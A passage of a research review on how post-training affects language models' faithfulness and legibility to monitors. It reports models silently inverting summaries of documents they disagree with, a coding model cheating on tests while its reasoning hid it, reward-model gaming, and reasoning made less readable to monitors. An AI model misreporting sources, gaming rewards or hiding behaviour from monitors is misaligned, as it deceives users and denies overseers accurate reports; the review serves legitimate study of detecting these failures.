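Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested whether models summarise a document accurately when they disagree with it. They wrote 940 pairs of documents in the style of a report on a large institutional study. The two documents in a pair differed only in their central claim. It agreed with what models generally believe in the confirming version and contradicted it in the opposing version. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim as written, even if the model added a separate disclaimer. The main measure is

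FaithGap = faithful share for confirming documents − faithful share for opposing documents

After SFT, Tülu 3 8B faithfully summarised 95.9% of the confirming documents and 89.6% of the opposing ones, a gap of 6.3 percentage points. After DPO, the figures were 96.2% and 70.1%, a gap of 26.1 points. The model did as well as before on claims it agreed with, so it had not become worse at summarising in general.

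The table gives the gap in points at each stage, first when the models summarised immediately and then when the prompt asked them to reason beforehand:

| Model | Immediate: SFT → DPO → RLVR | With reasoning: SFT → DPO → RLVR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tülu 3 8B | 6.3 → 26.1 → 23.2 | 19.1 → 21.6 → 22.0 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 4.2 → 31.2 → 31.4 | 15.3 → 26.1 → 26.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.0 → 11.3 → 11.6 | 9.0 → 15.1 → 12.4 |
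| Olmo 3 32B | 12.3 → 24.7 → 21.0 | 17.2 → 25.8 → 21.8 |

DPO widened the gap in every case, but by very different amounts. In Tülu 3 8B, it added 19.8 points (from 6.3 to 26.1) when the model summarised immediately, but only 2.5 when it reasoned first, because the SFT model already did badly when it reasoned first. The 19.8-point increase is therefore partly a result of the prompt.

DPO also made many of the failures harder to notice. In a silent inversion, the summary reverses the source's claim without indicating the change. For Tülu 3 70B, silent inversions rose from 2.8% of the opposing documents after SFT to 23.9% after DPO, while hedged summaries stayed at about 3.5%. On safety-related topics, such as health misinformation and social bias, silent inversions rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

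These rates probably don't apply to all kinds of text. When seven models summarised 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation, only 2 of 4,592 responses were silent inversions. The models still misreported many of the posts, usually by softening the claim. The posts were short and informal, so they may have conflicted less sharply with the models' beliefs than an authoritative report would.

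### What DPO adds to the gap

A gap measured after DPO includes any gap the SFT checkpoint already had. To separate the two contributions, Zahraei and colleagues trained their own models from the Llama-3.1-8B base model, using Tülu 3's data and recipe. Without the safety data, the gap was 8.7 points after SFT, and DPO added another 11.5. With the full data, the figures were 9.7 and 12.1. If the base model's gap is taken as zero, SFT accounts for over 40% of the final gap in both cases.

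Zahraei and colleagues call safety data a primary driver of the problem on safety-related topics. Removing that data reduced the final gap on those topics from 40.4 to 32.9 points, but most of the gap remained. Across all topics, the gap fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points, partly because it grew on factual and mathematical claims.

The preference signal may explain some of the rest. Tülu 3's reward model scored a faithful answer above an unfaithful one in 97.4% of pairs on subjective topics and 78.6% on safety-related ones. When the source stated a false fact, the faithful answer scored higher in only 23.1% of pairs. However, these answers came from fixed templates. With real model outputs on safety-related topics, the reward model's scores for faithful and unfaithful answers did not differ significantly.

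The choice of preference pairs matters. Rerunning DPO with faithful summaries of opposing documents as the preferred answers reduced the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points. The new run used only 1,119 pairs, so less training may also have helped. Either way, the result shows that DPO doesn't have to produce a large gap.

### How misreporting differs from unfaithful reasoning

FaithGap compares a summary with a document, and an auditor can read both. Tests of reasoning have no similar text to compare the reasoning with. A model could misreport a document and openly explain why in its reasoning, or summarise it perfectly after reasoning that had no influence on the summary.

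When the models reasoned first, their reasoning sometimes, but not always, showed an objection to the claim they went on to misreport. Claude Sonnet 4.6 most often argued that the source was misinformation and then declined to report its claim. Zahraei and colleagues consider this dangerous because the reasoning looks responsible, but a careful reader would at least see the objection. GPT-4o's failures more often followed reasoning about structure and style that didn't address whether the claim was true, so the reader would have no warning.

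A model's activations may contain information that its summary misreports. In the chat version of Gemma 3 27B, the difference between the activations for opposing and confirming documents lay almost entirely along one direction at layer 30. Removing that component made 11 of the 12 unfaithful summaries in a set of 30 cases faithful. The problem therefore seems to lie in how the model turns its activations into output, rather than in the activations becoming less legible. The test was small, though, and didn't include the base model, so it can't show whether post-training made the direction easier or harder to find.

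### The same behaviour can be easy or hard to find

The argument for a trade assumes that models with the same output can differ in legibility. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this with model organisms, which are models that researchers give a known behaviour so they can check whether their tools detect it. The behaviours were harmless: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military contexts.

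They trained each behaviour into 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 models in seven ways. In six, they fine-tuned a finished chat model on example conversations, documents describing the behaviour, or preference pairs, each with or without unrelated data. In the seventh, they built the behaviour into OLMo 2's original DPO data. They adjusted the training so that nearly all versions showed a given behaviour about equally often on relevant prompts.

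The researchers then looked for the behaviour on unrelated prompts, using steering, the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles' accuracy averaged 41.1% over the trained versions, but only 10.8% for those with the behaviour built into the DPO data. Those versions were usually among the two hardest to read with oracles and steering, although the logit lens gave a different result for Italian food.

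This confirms that models that behave alike can differ in legibility, but it doesn't show that the preference loss caused the difference. Szablewski and colleagues built the behaviour into a broad DPO stage but never into a comparable SFT stage, so the effect could come from diluting a few relevant examples among many others. Dilution isn't a complete explanation either, because adding an equal amount of unrelated data to the narrower fine-tuning lowered oracle accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

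The ranking of the training methods also changed from one behaviour to another and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. A second set of training data for the submarine behaviour, generated differently, made the behaviour harder to find with the logit lens and steering, even though the models showed it just as often.

A distillation experiment also suggests that the preference loss is not the only cause. The researchers trained new models, with a different architecture, to imitate the answers of models that already had a behaviour. Oracle accuracy averaged 28.9% for students of teachers trained on example conversations, but 5.6% for students of DPO-trained teachers. All the students learned by SFT, so SFT can also produce behaviour that is very hard to find. Much of the difference in accuracy seems to come from the content of the answers the students imitated.

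### Can probes read what a model learned from feedback?

A rising reward doesn't show what a model has learned. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against three popular reward models, all meant to measure general dialogue quality. The resulting models behaved very differently. One tended to hedge on sensitive requests instead of refusing them.

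Marks, Abdullah and colleagues tried to read what models had learned from feedback in their activations (*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, NeurIPS 2024). They used DPO to make four small models either more helpful or more toxic. They passed activations from the five layers that changed most through SAEs and trained probes on the resulting features. The probes distinguished the kind of text that training favoured from the kind it discouraged with at least 99.8% accuracy.

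The main results don't show that the probes detected anything learned from feedback, because they include neither a text-only baseline nor the same test on the models before DPO. These comparisons matter because a language model had rewritten the test texts to be clearly good or bad, and most models would probably represent such an obvious difference.

A harder test used reinforcement learning to make three of the models write positive film reviews. The reward depended on human ratings of individual words, from −4 for extremely negative to +4 for extremely positive. The probes correctly identified 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative words from the activations. But the rank correlation between the predicted and true ratings was at most 0.09, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

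The models may have learned little more than the sign of the feedback, or the probes may have missed the finer detail. In the larger Pythia model, predictions were more accurate for words the trained model wrote often, which slightly favours the first explanation. Marks and colleagues provide some evidence that feedback leaves a trace that probes can read, but no evidence that training made the models easier or harder to inspect overall.

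### When reward and readable reasoning conflict

Anwar and colleagues see written reasoning as serving two purposes. Training shapes it to help the model produce a rewarded answer, and a monitor later uses it to predict something else, such as whether the answer will be unsafe. The two purposes are compatible when the reasoning that helps the model also contains the information needed for that prediction.

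A reward for brevity conflicts directly with readability, because the model can drop steps that it doesn't need but a reader does. After GPT-OSS-120B was trained for 200 steps to reason more briefly, a judge's scores for the completeness and clarity of its reasoning fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but only from 3.96 to 3.87 on MMLU-Pro. Optimizing a model against a monitor can also make its reasoning less readable.

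### Training on faithfulness scores

If ordinary training doesn't reward legibility, developers could reward it explicitly. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled several chains of thought for each question and scored them on one test of faithfulness. They then trained with DPO, using the highest- and lowest-scoring chains as preference pairs, or with SFT on only the highest-scoring ones.

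The average gain over all the tests was 0.020 for DPO and 0.013 for SFT, small changes on scales that mostly run from −1 to 1. The training didn't reduce accuracy on average. It raised accuracy by 6 to 8 percentage points on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and left it almost unchanged on LogiQA, a set of logic questions.

Gains on one test didn't always carry over to others. In 8 of 12 cases, training on the inserted-mistake test worsened results on a test that paraphrases the reasoning and rewards a stable answer. A model can therefore become more sensitive to harmless changes as well as to mistakes. Sun and colleagues also left out tests with planted hints, so their results can't show whether this training would reduce concealment.

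The training method may matter too. Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou (2025), in *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, compared DPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 chat models on school mathematics. At 14 billion parameters, a judge rated the reasoning at 0.748 after GRPO and 0.576 after DPO, although accuracy was nearly equal. At 1.5 billion parameters, DPO scored slightly higher than GRPO (0.134 and 0.120).

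Mohammadi and colleagues call these ratings faithfulness, but the judge assessed only whether the reasoning was coherent and correct, not whether it influenced the answer. The comparison also leaves out the models' scores from before training, so it can't show whether either method raised them.

### Training for informative reasoning

Anwar and colleagues tried a different approach that doesn't require a faithfulness test or a monitor during training. They sample several chains of thought z₁, z₂ and so on for a prompt x, each followed by an answer o. The reward for each pair is

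rᵢ = (1 / length of oᵢ) · [ ln π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − ln( average of π(oᵢ | x, zₖ) over all k ) ]

The reward is high when an answer is much more likely after its own chain of thought than after the other sampled ones. Suppose there are two chains of thought, and a one-token answer has probability 0.9 after its own and 0.1 after the other. The average is 0.5, so the reward is ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the answer were equally likely after both, the reward would be 0, because the reasoning wouldn't help predict it.

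The method focuses on the least informative reasoning. It also penalises changes in which answers follow from a given chain of thought, which discourages the model from giving familiar words new meanings.

The researchers applied this training to a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Two language models and a linear probe then tried to predict from partial reasoning whether the eventual response would be safe. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe responses, before and after training:

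| Benchmark | GPT-4.1-nano monitor | Qwen3.5-35B monitor | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench | 60.5% → 70.2% | 63.8% → 74.6% | 71.4% → 80.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 64.1% → 67.4% | 68.1% → 73.4% | 74.1% → 77.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 61.3% → 66.1% | 64.5% → 69.8% | 68.5% → 73.6% |

Both the text and the activations became more informative, so making one easier to inspect doesn't have to make the other harder to inspect. The two improvements may have the same cause, however, because the probe read the activation at the end of the partial reasoning, and that activation depends on what the model has just written.

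The method could also repair damage from other training. For the GPT-OSS-120B model trained to be brief, it recovered 56% of the lost rating on GPQA-Diamond and kept 80% of the savings in length. Another test used a coding model that often cheated on its tests while its reasoning hid the fact. The training raised the share of cheating that a monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%, and the monitor afterward wrongly flagged 3.9% of the other solutions. Without the penalty on changed meanings, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating but wrongly flagged 20.1% of the other solutions.

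The main drawback is that the reasoning gets longer. On questions of ethical judgment, GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning grew from an average of 33 sentences to 61. The share of chains of thought with at least one passage that clearly affected the answer rose only from 15% to 18%, well within the margin of error. Such passages also became less frequent relative to the length of the text, so a reader had to read much more to find them.

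The training can change behaviour as well as reasoning. The coding model's rate of genuinely correct solutions rose from 11.2% to 48.6%, mainly because the model reasoned differently, in ways that led to correct code. The improvement was welcome, but it means developers can't assume that this training exposes a model's existing behaviour without changing it.

A model can also learn to game any score for its reasoning. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) used reinforcement learning to raise the scores given by process reward models, which rate the quality of reasoning. With one reward model, the score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. With another, the score reached its maximum within 100 steps while accuracy fell to zero. A test that rephrased the reasoning suggested that nearly half of the increase in score may have come from style.

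Anwar and colleagues lower this risk by keeping judges and monitors out of the training, though the model could still game the objective itself. They also checked whether GPT-OSS-120B had become better at controlling its reasoning, which could help a model evade a monitor. On GPQA, they found no meaningful increase in this ability after adjusting for reasoning length.
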